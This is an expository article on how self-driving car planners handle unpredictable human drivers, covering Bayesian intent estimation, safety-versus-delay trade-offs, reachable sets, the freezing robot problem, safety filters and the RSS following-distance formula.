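# Safe and time-efficient planning for self-driving cars among unpredictable human drivers

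## How a self-driving car plans around human drivers

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Most other vehicles on public roads still have human drivers, and no sensor can measure what those drivers are about to do. Motion planning is the branch of engineering that deals with this problem. Engineers call the self-driving car under discussion the ego car, and the software that chooses its path and speed the planner. Several times a second, the planner must decide where the ego car should be over the next few seconds, while everyone nearby is making the same decision for themselves.

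A conservative planner slows down or waits to guard against behaviour that is possible but unlikely, and if it is too cautious, passengers are left sitting at junctions. An assertive planner takes smaller gaps and relies on other people to respond, as confident human drivers do, which saves time but causes crashes when taken too far. Much of the research is about how to reduce delays without causing more crashes.

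### The planning cycle

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the conventional design as a chain of modules, each feeding the next. The chain begins with sensors. On Waymo's robotaxis, lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings, radar measures distance and speed, and cameras detect traffic lights and construction zones. Software matches these measurements to a detailed map to find the car's position. A perception module turns the measurements into a list of objects with positions and velocities, and a prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, a span called the forecast's horizon. The planner uses the forecasts to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. A controller then converts the trajectory into commands for the steering,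 throttle and brakes.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a 2026 comparison of driving systems, lists three layers of planning: the route to the destination, the behaviour (such as yielding or going) and the exact motion. Other drivers hardly affect the route but matter a great deal to the choice of behaviour, which is where planners most often use explicit probabilities.

A self-driving car can usually measure how other cars are moving more easily than it can tell what their drivers intend. Waymo (2024) says its sixth-generation sensors reach up to 500 metres in all directions, day and night. An oncoming car at 50 km/h needs about 36 seconds to cover that distance. So unless something blocks the view, the self-driving car has a good measurement of the other car's position and speed long before the two meet. Its software can only infer whether the other driver means to give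 way.

A plan may reach several seconds ahead, but the car carries out only the start of it. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) built a planner that applies the first control command of each plan, measures the scene again and replans, using the rest of the old plan as a starting point. Replanning has to be quick. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) calculates that a car which replans every three steps, at ten steps a second, can take up to 0.3 seconds to respond to something new. In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) allowed 0.2 seconds per plan, and their software needed 0.191 seconds with three other vehicles in the scene and a plan only two manoeuvres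 deep. Fast replanning corrects many bad forecasts before they do harm, but a better forecast comes too late once the car is across another driver's lane.

Recent systems separate their modules less clearly, and some use a single network that learns the whole task, from sensor data to steering. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports a move from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. But the learned model described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) still outputs objects, predictions of what other road users will do and candidate trajectories, and a separate layer on the car checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

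### A left turn across traffic

Most of the difficulty appears in one manoeuvre, a left turn at a junction without signals in a country that drives on the right. The ego car must cross the lane of an oncoming car, whose driver may continue straight, slow down to let the ego car through, or turn. A right turn would bring the oncoming car into the same road that the ego car is entering, while a left turn would take it away from that road.

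In *Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Shu, Yu and colleagues (2020) count left turns at such junctions among the field's formidable problems because the oncoming driver's intention is unknown. People find them hard too. Huang and colleagues cite a US government study which found that 40% of crashes in 2008 were related to intersections. The critical reason was a false assumption about what someone else would do in 8.4% of those intersection-related crashes, and a misjudged gap or speed in 5.5%.

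Traffic law generally requires a turning car not to obstruct others, so here the self-driving car has to give way. But the oncoming driver may wave it through, and drivers also break the rule, so the law alone doesn't determine who goes first. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) considers the reverse case, in which the self-driving car is going straight and a human driver wants to turn across its path. It concludes that violations are frequent enough that the self-driving car must be ready to yield despite its right of way.

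Drivers differ in how they drive as well as where they are going. In its left-turn test, *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties* (2024) gives each driver a hidden type that combines a route (straight or left) with a style (aggressive or conservative). With four types per driver, there are sixteen combinations for two drivers and sixty-four for three, which is one reason planners run short of time.

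### What watching can settle

Only some of the ego car's uncertainty about the oncoming driver shrinks as the two cars approach each other. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the standard terms epistemic uncertainty, for the part that learning can reduce, and aleatory uncertainty, for the part that no knowledge can reduce. It classes uncertainty about a driver's internal state, meaning intentions and disposition, as epistemic. In its freeway simulations, each driver has settled habits, such as a preferred time gap to the car in front, which ranges from 1.0 second for the most aggressive drivers to 2.0 seconds for the most timid. The simulator also adds a small random acceleration at every step. An observer who follows a driver for a while can estimate the preferred gap but still cannot predict the next random acceleration.

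Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) separate ambiguity about intent from the variation within each intent, much as Sunberg and Kochenderfer do, but they call all uncertainty about human behaviour aleatoric because more data will not remove it. The disagreement is mostly about which data is meant. Watching a particular driver for one more second may reveal what that driver is going to do, even though a million more recordings of other people at junctions will not.

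Waiting, or edging forward to see what happens, gives the planner information only about the reducible part of its uncertainty. It can guard against momentary variation by leaving a larger gap or driving more slowly.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

A belief is the set of probabilities that the software assigns to a driver's possible intentions or styles. Bayes' rule says how a new observation should change it. For each intention, multiply the old probability by the chance of seeing that observation if the intention were the true one, then divide by the sum of all these products so that the new probabilities add up to one:

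new belief(i) = P(observation | i) × old belief(i) ÷ Σⱼ P(observation | j) × old belief(j)

Suppose that, before the oncoming driver has shown anything, the belief is 60% for continuing, 30% for slowing to give way and 10% for turning. The car then loses a little speed over half a second. Drivers who mean to give way often do that, and so do drivers who are about to turn. Drivers who mean to continue do it now and then, for no reason that matters. With made-up but plausible chances for each, the update goes like this:

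| Intention | Old belief | Chance of this slowing | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Slow to give way | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.62 |
| Turn | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.17 |

The products sum to 0.290, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. If the car keeps slowing for another half second and the same chances apply, the probability of "continue" drops to about 4%. "Turn" stays near 18% because drivers slow down both to turn and to give way, so slowing hardly distinguishes the two. A turn signal or a change of heading would distinguish them. The second update also treats the second half second as independent evidence. If the driver has merely lifted a foot from the accelerator for a whole second, the software has counted the same lapse twice, and its estimate is overconfident.

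In a working system, the values in the middle column come from data. Huang and colleagues had several people drive the oncoming car by remote control in a simulator, 100 times in all. For "go forward" and "slow down", they computed the average path and the spread around it at each moment. They then used the distance between an observed stretch of driving and each average path to calculate how likely that driving was under each manoeuvre. Their software rated the correct manoeuvre most likely in 96.19% of tests.

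The planner must still decide how to act on its belief about what other drivers intend. In the junction example of Cooke and colleagues, a risk-seeking planner acts on the most likely case and drives on without adjusting its speed, while a risk-averse one stops until the other drivers' intentions are clear. A risk-neutral planner minimises the average cost over all outcomes, which can still end in a collision. In heavy traffic, risk aversion can keep a car from moving, a failure that roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

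### Measuring safety and efficiency

Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that nobody can guarantee a car will never be in a collision, since another driver can always force one. So researchers measure how often dangerous events happen. The simplest measure is the share of runs that end in a collision. Because collisions are rare in competent driving, many tests also record what comes before them, such as hard braking, the smallest distance between two vehicles, or a short time to collision. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) explains that the simulation benchmark nuPlan computes time to collision as how long two road users would take to hit each other if both kept their current speed and heading.

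Efficiency is progress made per unit of time. For the left turn, it can mean the delay before the ego car clears the junction or the share of attempts in which it gets across at all. In simulated left turns, Mustafa and colleagues found that their planner had no collisions and deadlocked in 5% of runs, while a planner that forecast the other cars without accounting for its own next move collided in 5% and deadlocked in 15%. Each planner had only 20 runs, so the difference was one collision and two deadlocks.

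Safety measures that stand in for collisions need careful interpretation. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's test, the self-driving car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost of four freeway lanes within 1,000 metres. They found no suitable model of how human drivers behave in the moments before a crash, so they used simulated drivers who never crash. They marked a run unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 metres per second squared or fell below 15 metres per second. Driving too slowly therefore counts as unsafe in their study, and it also takes longer.

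nuPlan folds everything into one score. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, built it on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, and it includes closed-loop simulation, in which the ego car's choices change how the scene unfolds and other vehicles can respond to them. The score averages time to collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human driver on the same route (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It then multiplies the average by factors that can wipe it out. An at-fault collision can reduce the score to zero, and so can a failure to make enough progress, which means that a car cannot win by standing still. A car that covers half the human's distance and is otherwise perfect scores 13.5 out of 16, or 0.84. *GRID-Planner* (2026) still reports this score as a main result.

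Someone has to choose the weights in such a score, which determine how much added danger a given time saving can offset. A faster, riskier planner can therefore get the same total as a slower, safer one.

### The Pareto frontier

One way to avoid picking weights is to keep the measures apart. A result is Pareto-optimal if no measure can improve without another getting worse, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all such results. Huang and colleagues put four planners through the left turn, 1,000 times each, against an oncoming car that either went forward or slowed down:

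| Planner | Turns without collision | Average time of those turns |
|---|---|---|
| Treats both manoeuvres as equally likely | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Assumes that the other car will slow | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Turns once the other car brakes past a threshold | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Updates a belief, with collision risk held to 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s |

The belief-updating planner is safer and faster than the threshold rule. It is as safe as the equal-odds planner and almost a second faster, a saving of a tenth of the turning time. Only the reckless planner is faster, and its average time excludes the 43% of attempts that went wrong. The belief-updating and reckless planners are therefore the only two of the four on the frontier, and hardly anyone would want the reckless one.

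A planner can save time by accepting more risk. In the same study's lane-change test, raising the permitted risk from 0.1% to 1% cut the average time from 24.67 to 23.19 seconds, while the share of runs without a collision fell from 100% to 99.8%. In the left turn, the planner behaved essentially like the reckless one when the risk limit was removed.

Knowing more about the other driver improves the tradeoff between safety and time. The equal-odds planner used the same search method as the belief-updating one but kept its odds at fifty-fifty whatever the other car did, so it lost a second by ignoring evidence. That second is not a reliable estimate of the saving on real streets, because the oncoming car had only two options and the software had its exact position.

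Sunberg and Kochenderfer traced the trade-off between safety and success for each planner by varying the weight on safety, with 5,000 simulated runs for each point. One planner treated each driver's style as newly random at every moment, so it could not learn from watching. It was safe but reached the far lane in at most 80% of runs, whatever the weight on safety. Another assumed every driver was average, and it reached the far lane often but caused many unsafe events. Compared with these two, the planner that most fully included its uncertainty about each driver's style in its plans typically halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by half. An idealised planner that knew every driver's style exactly showed the most that such knowledge could improve performance.

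At two points on the curves, a heavier penalty for unsafe events led to more runs with an unsafe event. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest this was probably because the more cautious car stayed on the road longer and so met more situations that it could not predict with its poor model of other drivers. Hard braking per kilometre still fell. The benefit of observing other drivers depended on how closely their habits were related. When all of a driver's habits went together, so that someone who liked to go fast also followed closely, a few observations were enough to infer the rest, and even a simple planner that used only its average estimate of each driver performed nearly as well as the idealised one. When the habits were unrelated, the simpler planners performed much worse than the idealised one.

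## Why uncertainty about drivers makes a car wait

A self-driving car waiting to turn left can measure an oncoming car's position accurately, but the turn takes several seconds, and the other driver may speed up or slow down in that time. A cautious planner keeps clear of every position the other car could reach. The more positions it has to avoid, the longer the gap in traffic it needs, and long gaps are rare.

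### How possible positions spread out

Take an oncoming car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) whose driver may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared or brake at up to 3. Over t seconds, a constant acceleration a moves a car ½at² metres away from where steady driving would have put it. At full acceleration this car is therefore t² metres ahead of its steady-speed position, and at full braking it is 1.5t² metres behind. Engineers call the set of positions it could occupy its reachable set. Here the set covers 2.5t² metres of road:

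| Time ahead | Length of road the car could be on |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 10 m |
| 3 s | 22.5 m |
| 4 s | 40 m |

After one second the uncertainty is about half a car length, and after four it is about nine car lengths. (The formula holds for five seconds, at which point the braking car has stopped.)

Forecasts that use probabilities instead of hard limits spread out too. The Kalman filter, a common tool for tracking moving objects, alternates between predicting where an object will be and correcting that prediction with a new measurement. A forecast has no new measurements to correct it. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that the filter's uncertainty then grows at every step, so without a very good model of how people move, the forecast soon becomes uninformative. Roboticists call this an uncertainty explosion. The growth is somewhat slower than the worst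 case if the filter treats a driver's accelerations as independent random nudges, because the nudges partly cancel. The typical error then grows with t¹·⁵, compared with t² for a driver who keeps a foot on one pedal.

### From distance to delay

Suppose that the left turn takes 3.5 seconds and the oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and ignore the lengths of the cars and any extra margin. If the oncoming car is certain to hold its speed, it must be at least 52.5 metres away when the turn begins. If it may accelerate, it could cover another 12.25 metres during the turn, so it must be at least 64.75 metres away, which is a gap of about 4.3 seconds at its initial speed.

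A car that is 64.75 metres away could reach the crossing point in 3.5 seconds by accelerating or in 4.3 seconds at a steady speed. If its driver brakes at the limit, it stops after 37.5 metres, short of the crossing point. A planner that guards against every possibility has to allow for the car arriving in 3.5 seconds, even if the driver is slowing down to let the self-driving car through.

Engineers have long known how to turn a required gap into a waiting time. Cowan (1984), in *Adams' formula revised*, gives a result that Adams derived in 1936 for a pedestrian crossing a road, and the same reasoning works for a car crossing a lane. If cars pass at random at an average rate q, and the person waiting needs a gap of g seconds, then

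mean wait = (e^(qg) − qg − 1) ÷ q

The formula has a simple explanation. With random traffic, the chance that the next g seconds are free of cars is e^(−qg). On average, the person therefore has to let e^(qg) − 1 gaps go by before a long enough one comes along. Multiplying that number by the average length of the gaps that are too short gives the mean wait. For traffic of 720 cars an hour, q is 0.2 cars per second, and for 1,080 cars an hour it is 0.3:

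| Gap needed | Chance that a gap is long enough (720 cars/h) | Mean wait (720 cars/h) | Mean wait (1,080 cars/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | 50% | 1.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 4.3 s | 42% | 2.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 8 s | 20% | 11.8 s | 25.4 s |

Guarding against acceleration adds about a second per turn at the lower flow, which few passengers would notice. The added wait grows steeply as the required gap gets longer. Requiring one more second of gap adds about one second to the mean wait when the gap is near 3.5 seconds, and about four seconds when it is near 8.

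Requiring an 8-second gap leaves the car 4.5 seconds to spare after it finishes the turn. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports similar margins in left-turn tests. In 221 of the 266 runs that ended without a collision, the self-driving car entered the shared area at least five seconds after the other car left it. In 248, the other car was already more than 15 metres past. Despite this caution, some runs ended in a collision, and in those the self-driving car had been braking from the start.

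The waiting times in the table are for a car at the head of the queue that has to cross one stream of traffic. Cars behind it wait longer. The times also assume that the car demands the same gap every time. Troutbeck and Brilon, in *Unsignalized Intersection Theory*, call this unrealistic for human drivers, who differ from one another and sometimes reject a gap and then accept a shorter one, but they say the resulting error is only a few percent. The assumption probably fits a planner with a fixed rule better than it fits people.

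The assumption of random arrivals is a bigger problem. Troutbeck and Brilon note that this model predicts many gaps of less than a second, which real traffic does not have. That hardly matters in light traffic, since nobody would accept such a gap anyway, but the model is poor at high flows. In Cowan's model, cars travel in bunches, about two seconds apart, with random gaps between the bunches. With his formula and the bunch sizes he suggests for streams that have just merged, the mean waits at 720 cars an hour rise to about 5.9, 8.0 and 25.9 seconds. Part of that increase comes from Cowan's assumption that nobody starts to cross until two seconds after the last car in a bunch. With either formula, requiring an 8-second gap instead of a 3.5-second gap multiplies the wait by at least four.

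### When every path looks unsafe

Caution makes a car wait longer when there is one oncoming lane, and it can cause the freezing robot problem when many people are moving in different directions. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) explains that the planner draws a region around each person's predicted path, large enough to contain the uncertainty. Once the scene is complex enough, these regions together cover every route, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves, even though a usable path typically exists.

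Planners that assume the worst are especially likely to make a car wait. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that worst-case reasoning works without an accurate forecast of behaviour, as long as people stay within the assumed limits, but is known to cause freezing in dense crowds.

Trautman and Krause argued that people get through crowds because they make room for one another, and that a planner leaves this out when it predicts each person separately. Better prediction would shrink the regions, but they claimed that the quality of individual predictions and the amount of uncertainty in them "have little to do with" the problem.

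Trautman's thesis gives the full argument. Suppose a robot scores each path by its length plus penalties for hitting anyone, so lower scores are better. Suppose also that it has a perfect forecast of where each of n people will walk, and that nothing it does will change their paths. The robot must then find a route between n fixed tracks. Each additional person takes up some of the remaining space, so the lowest possible score can only rise, and in an area of fixed size there is eventually no route left. Uncertainty blocks off still more space, so a robot with imperfect forecasts is worse off.

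Even a robot that predicts people's paths perfectly will go all the way around just two or three people walking shoulder to shoulder, because there is no space between them, although they would have stepped apart to let it through. In one of Trautman's trials in a university cafeteria, a robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the 2010 one. It shows that predicting each person separately fails in a dense enough crowd, but not how dense the crowd must be. Trautman accepts that better individual forecasts prevent freezing below some density.

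"Perfect prediction" here means a forecast that is perfect only if the robot has no effect on anyone. If people would step aside when the robot moved forward, the forecast would miss this. The argument is therefore about forecasts that ignore the robot's influence, however precise they are.

Both points apply to the left turn. If a planner could predict with certainty that each oncoming driver would hold a steady speed, then at 720 cars an hour it could accept a 3.5-second gap instead of a 4.3-second one, and its mean wait would fall from 2.5 to 1.6 seconds. A planner that had required an 8-second gap would save ten seconds per turn. So in moderate traffic, separate prediction contributes a good deal to the delay. But if the cars come in a long line, two seconds apart, no gap is long enough even with perfect prediction, and the ego car can cross only if someone slows down for it.

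Experiments with robots among pedestrians give the claim mixed support. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, ran the same controller with two kinds of forecast. One was a simple rule that kept each person's current velocity constant, and the other came from a neural network. When three people and the robot swapped corners of a small room, the network's average error was 0.26 metres, against 0.39 for the simple rule. The network was also more accurate when a person deliberately ignored the robot and when a person suddenly turned back. Yet the robot was no safer and no faster with the better forecasts. With one sampled future instead of twenty, the network was more accurate than the simple rule only in the corner-swapping test.

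Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested 80 people who built block towers in pairs while a robot drove between the tables in a space 3.5 metres square. The robot used five methods in turn to predict people's motion. When its predictions had lower error, the people and the team were slightly less productive. A robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest.

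More accurate forecasts alone may not solve the problem, partly because average error doesn't distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones. A forecast that underestimates a person's speed can make the robot cut in front of them and block their way, while another forecast with the same average error does no harm.

But Stratton and colleagues also found evidence against the other half of the claim, that people make room. They measured how much each party's movements helped to avoid an approaching collision, with zero meaning no contribution. With a small robot in Michigan, the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04, which means that people on average moved slightly into its way. With a much heavier robot in Toulouse, the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. A planner that assumed equal cooperation would have been wrong at both sites.

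Trautman warned that a robot that assumes everyone will give way would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. But in his cafeteria trials, a planner that didn't model mutual cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that did.

These people were walking near indoor robots, not driving, and they had no lanes or rules of priority. The robots in Stratton and colleagues' study moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. The closest evidence from driving is *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), which examined planners that closely combine prediction and planning. It found that they generally failed to make good use of predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate, and that popular tests built on the nuPlan driving data contain too little of the complex interaction in which prediction should matter most. If a better forecast doesn't improve a planner's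 performance, the planner may be bad at using it.

### What replanning changes

Frequent replanning lets the ego car use many gaps that the planner at first rejects, because new measurements shrink the spread of the other cars' possible positions back to roughly the measurement error. Suppose the ego car is approaching the junction and could turn in four seconds, between two oncoming cars that are 90 metres apart. By then the front car may have braked and be 24 metres behind its expected position, while the rear car may have gained 16 metres. That would leave only 50 metres, which is too little, so the planner rejects the gap. Four seconds later, if both drivers have held their speed, the sensors measure the full 90 metres and the ego car can go.

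It cannot remove the uncertainty about the turn itself. When the planner decides whether to turn, it still has to allow for what the rear driver may do over the next 3.5 seconds, so it needs 64.75 metres unless the ego car could stop partway without blocking the lane.

The standard method also makes each plan more cautious than it needs to be. As Trautman describes it, the planner looks for the best fixed path given the measurements so far, as if no more were coming, although more always do. Some researchers have therefore kept the predicted uncertainty artificially low, at the level of measurement error, because they expect replanning to correct mistakes. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, object that this cannot prevent freezing, for the same reason that perfect separate prediction cannot. Keeping the uncertainty artificially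 low also makes the forecasts understate the risk.

Replanning can also make matters worse. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) counts oscillating between two directions as a form of freezing. Oscillation can happen when two plans are almost equally good and small changes in the measurements keep reversing the choice. A car that repeatedly creeps forward and brakes loses time and confuses drivers trying to work out whether it is going. Even without oscillation, a planner may keep putting off the turn because the penalty for waiting one more cycle always looks small. Mustafa and colleagues simulated left turns, and one of the planners they compared with their own waited needlessly for the approaching car to pass.

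Shortening the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem. If the car plans only two seconds ahead, the forecasts are less uncertain, but the plan ends with the ego car partway through a 3.5-second turn.

### Stopping for no good reason

Excess caution can also come from fixed rules in the software, even when no difficult driver is involved. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) built a tool that searches for such cases automatically. Needless stops were hard to define, since a car should stop if something is in its way, so they wrote down conditions, based on normal driving practice, under which nearby objects or vehicles should not make a car abandon its manoeuvre. The tool then varied the scene within those conditions and looked for cases where the planner abandoned the manoeuvre anyway.

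One study found nine flaws in three planners from two open-source driving systems. Eight could keep a car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently, and the ninth could cause an emergency stop. Someone could trigger the flaws on purpose with ordinary objects or vehicles that were not blocking the road, but the same situations could also arise by chance.

Wan and colleagues looked for excess caution because they expected companies to favor it, since a single fatal crash can badly damage a company and a needless stop usually does it much less harm. A needless stop can still be dangerous on a fast road, and a stopped car can hold up the traffic behind it, as robotaxis have done. The planners they tested used hand-written rules, and the demonstrations used simulation and recorded sensor data, so the count of nine does not indicate how often today's commercial cars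 stop without cause.

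## Guarantees against the worst a driver could do

Engineers can prove that a plan avoids a collision as long as other drivers stay within stated limits, such as a maximum rate of braking or turning. Wider limits cover more of the things that drivers occasionally do, but they make trips take longer.

### Computing where another car could be

Calculating a reachable set starts with choosing limits on how a car can move. For example, *Risk-aware motion planning for automated vehicle among human-driven cars* (Ge, Schürmann and colleagues) assumes that a car can accelerate or brake at up to 4 metres per second squared and change its heading by up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) per second, with a small allowance for disturbances.

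In *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024), the software starts from the other car's measured position and speed. It applies every permitted control for one short time step, collects all the states that could result, and discards any that break a fixed limit such as a maximum speed. It then repeats this from the remaining states. For each step, it keeps only the positions and enlarges them by the car's outline.

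Cars also move between time steps, so *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) draws a rectangle around each pair of consecutive regions. The rectangle is larger than it needs to be and excludes some road the car could safely use, but a region that was too small would invalidate the proof.

Finally, the planner looks for a trajectory that stays outside the other car's region at every moment. This quickly becomes difficult in traffic. A car that can accelerate sideways at 2 metres per second squared can move 4 metres to either side in two seconds, more than the width of a typical lane. Its region then covers part of both neighbouring lanes, although almost every driver stays in lane. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*,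 conclude that the method is practical only over short horizons.

Some of this caution is unnecessary because the ego car keeps replanning. But *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* points out that if a fault cuts off the sensors just after the car has made a plan, the car will get no later observations, so avoiding every position other drivers could reach is justified.

### Collision avoidance as a game

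Hamilton-Jacobi analysis takes the ego car's responses into account. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes it as a pursuit game in which the human driver tries to cause a collision and the ego car tries to escape. The analysis finds every combination of positions and speeds from which the human driver can force a collision even if the ego car responds perfectly. Engineers call these combinations the backward reachable set, and the ego car must stay out of it.

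Leung and colleagues gave each combination x a value V. It is roughly the separation, in metres, that would be left if the human driver did everything possible to hit the ego car and the ego car did everything possible to avoid it. If V is zero or negative, the ego car cannot be sure of escaping. The software starts from collisions, where V is known, and works backwards in time. The ego car's best action is

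u* = arg max_u min_h ∇V(x) · f(x, u, h)

Here u is the ego car's control, h is the human driver's, and f describes how the relative positions and speeds change. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes. For each possible u, the software finds the h that reduces V fastest, then picks the u whose worst case is least bad.

The team described the two cars with seven numbers, including their relative position and heading. Even a coarse grid over these numbers had almost ten million points, and the calculation ran for about 70 hours. On the road, the car only had to look up the stored answers, which it did 100 times a second. Each additional number multiplies the size of the grid, so the team handled one other car at a time. They also assumed that the human's car was no faster than the ego car, because a faster pursuer could eventually catch the ego car from any distance.

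If other drivers might choose any manoeuvre, hardly any position in traffic is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, note that a car surrounded by others cannot rule out a collision, and that avoiding every such situation would mean staying in the car park. *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives an example with only two other cars, in which the ego car can safely avoid one human driver until a second human-driven car appears behind it.

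Leung and colleagues found that V was about 0.5 when two cars drove side by side in neighbouring lanes at 8 metres per second. A driver who swerved could bring it down to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. Requiring V to stay above 0.5 might give the steering enough time to respond, but it would also stop the ego car from swapping lanes with a cooperative driver. Even when V only had to stay above 0.05, a simulated car that stayed in its own lane, slightly off-centre, could make the ego car swerve.

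### Safety filters

A safety filter lets the main planner drive normally and overrides it only when its command would take the car out of a safe set. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition that such a set must meet: from every state in it, at least one available command keeps the car inside. The planner can use probabilities and take small gaps because the filter can still keep the car in the safe set if a driver does something unexpected.

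Leung and colleagues compared two filters on a full-size car, both of which took effect when V fell to 0.05. One ignored the planner and took the best avoidance action. The other chose the command that kept closest to the planned path without reducing V in the worst case. The car had to swap lanes with a virtual car that a person drove with a joystick, sometimes swerving carelessly into the real car's path.

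The switching filter often braked hard and steered sharply. The filter that stayed close to the plan was almost as safe as the switching filter and almost as smooth as a controller with no filter. The comparison measured efficiency by how low the forces on the car were, so it does not show how much time the filter saved. In some faster runs, the self-driving car swerved completely out of its lane. The team added a limit at the road's edge, which kept the car on the road in simulation.

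In a further simulation, a controller that assumed the human would hold a steady speed and heading collided when the human curved into its lane. The worst-case filter, which guards against more than one possible future, avoided the collision.

But the guarantee failed. V fell below zero with both filters, so a driver making the best possible attempt to hit the ego car could have succeeded. The calculation assumed that the ego car could change its steering instantly, but the real car needed about two seconds to turn its wheels from one steering limit to the other. A guarantee can therefore fail even when human drivers stay within the limits set for them, if the ego car cannot do what the model assumes.

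### Always having a safe stop

In fail-safe planning, each plan has an ordinary part and a manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop. The software checks both against the reachable sets before the car follows the plan. If the software can't find a new plan that passes this check in the next cycle, the car carries out the stop from its current plan. The car always has a checked stop available because it switches to a new plan only after that plan passes.

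This saves time because the planner doesn't have to prove in advance that the whole path through a junction is clear. A car that approaches a left turn at 5 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs about 3.1 metres to stop once it starts braking. It can keep rolling until it is about that far from the oncoming lane, then use the latest measurements to decide whether to stop. The planner can't count stopping in the oncoming lane as safe, so before the car enters, it must still verify that the car can get all the way across.

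*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) applies the idea to junctions where something blocks the view. The planner assumes that a car may be hidden there, with any position and speed within a stated range, and computes where that car could go. In three test scenarios, it prevented every collision and kept the self-driving car moving reasonably quickly. The paper also proposes using predictions to set the approach speed, so that the car can approach faster when a conflict is unlikely and still stop, though less comfortably, if the prediction is wrong.

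If another driver exceeds the assumed limits, the stopping path may no longer be clear. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a driver behind from hitting the ego car when it stops. The ego car also abandons its manoeuvre when it stops, so it will be slow if it often has to stop this way.

### A formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a less demanding standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its main idea comes from the legal duty of care, under which a driver must allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything they could physically do. An RSS car should never cause a collision, although someone else may still hit it.

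The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ (2b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2b_f)

The terms are:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during its response time.
- b_r is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
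- b_f is the most that the front car will brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the rear car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared during its response time of 0.5 seconds. If it does, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second before braking. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 metres per second squared, stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead, the safe gap is 22.0 metres.

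| Front car's hardest braking | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 13.7 m |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 27.0 m |
| Stops instantly | 65.4 m | 47.0 m |

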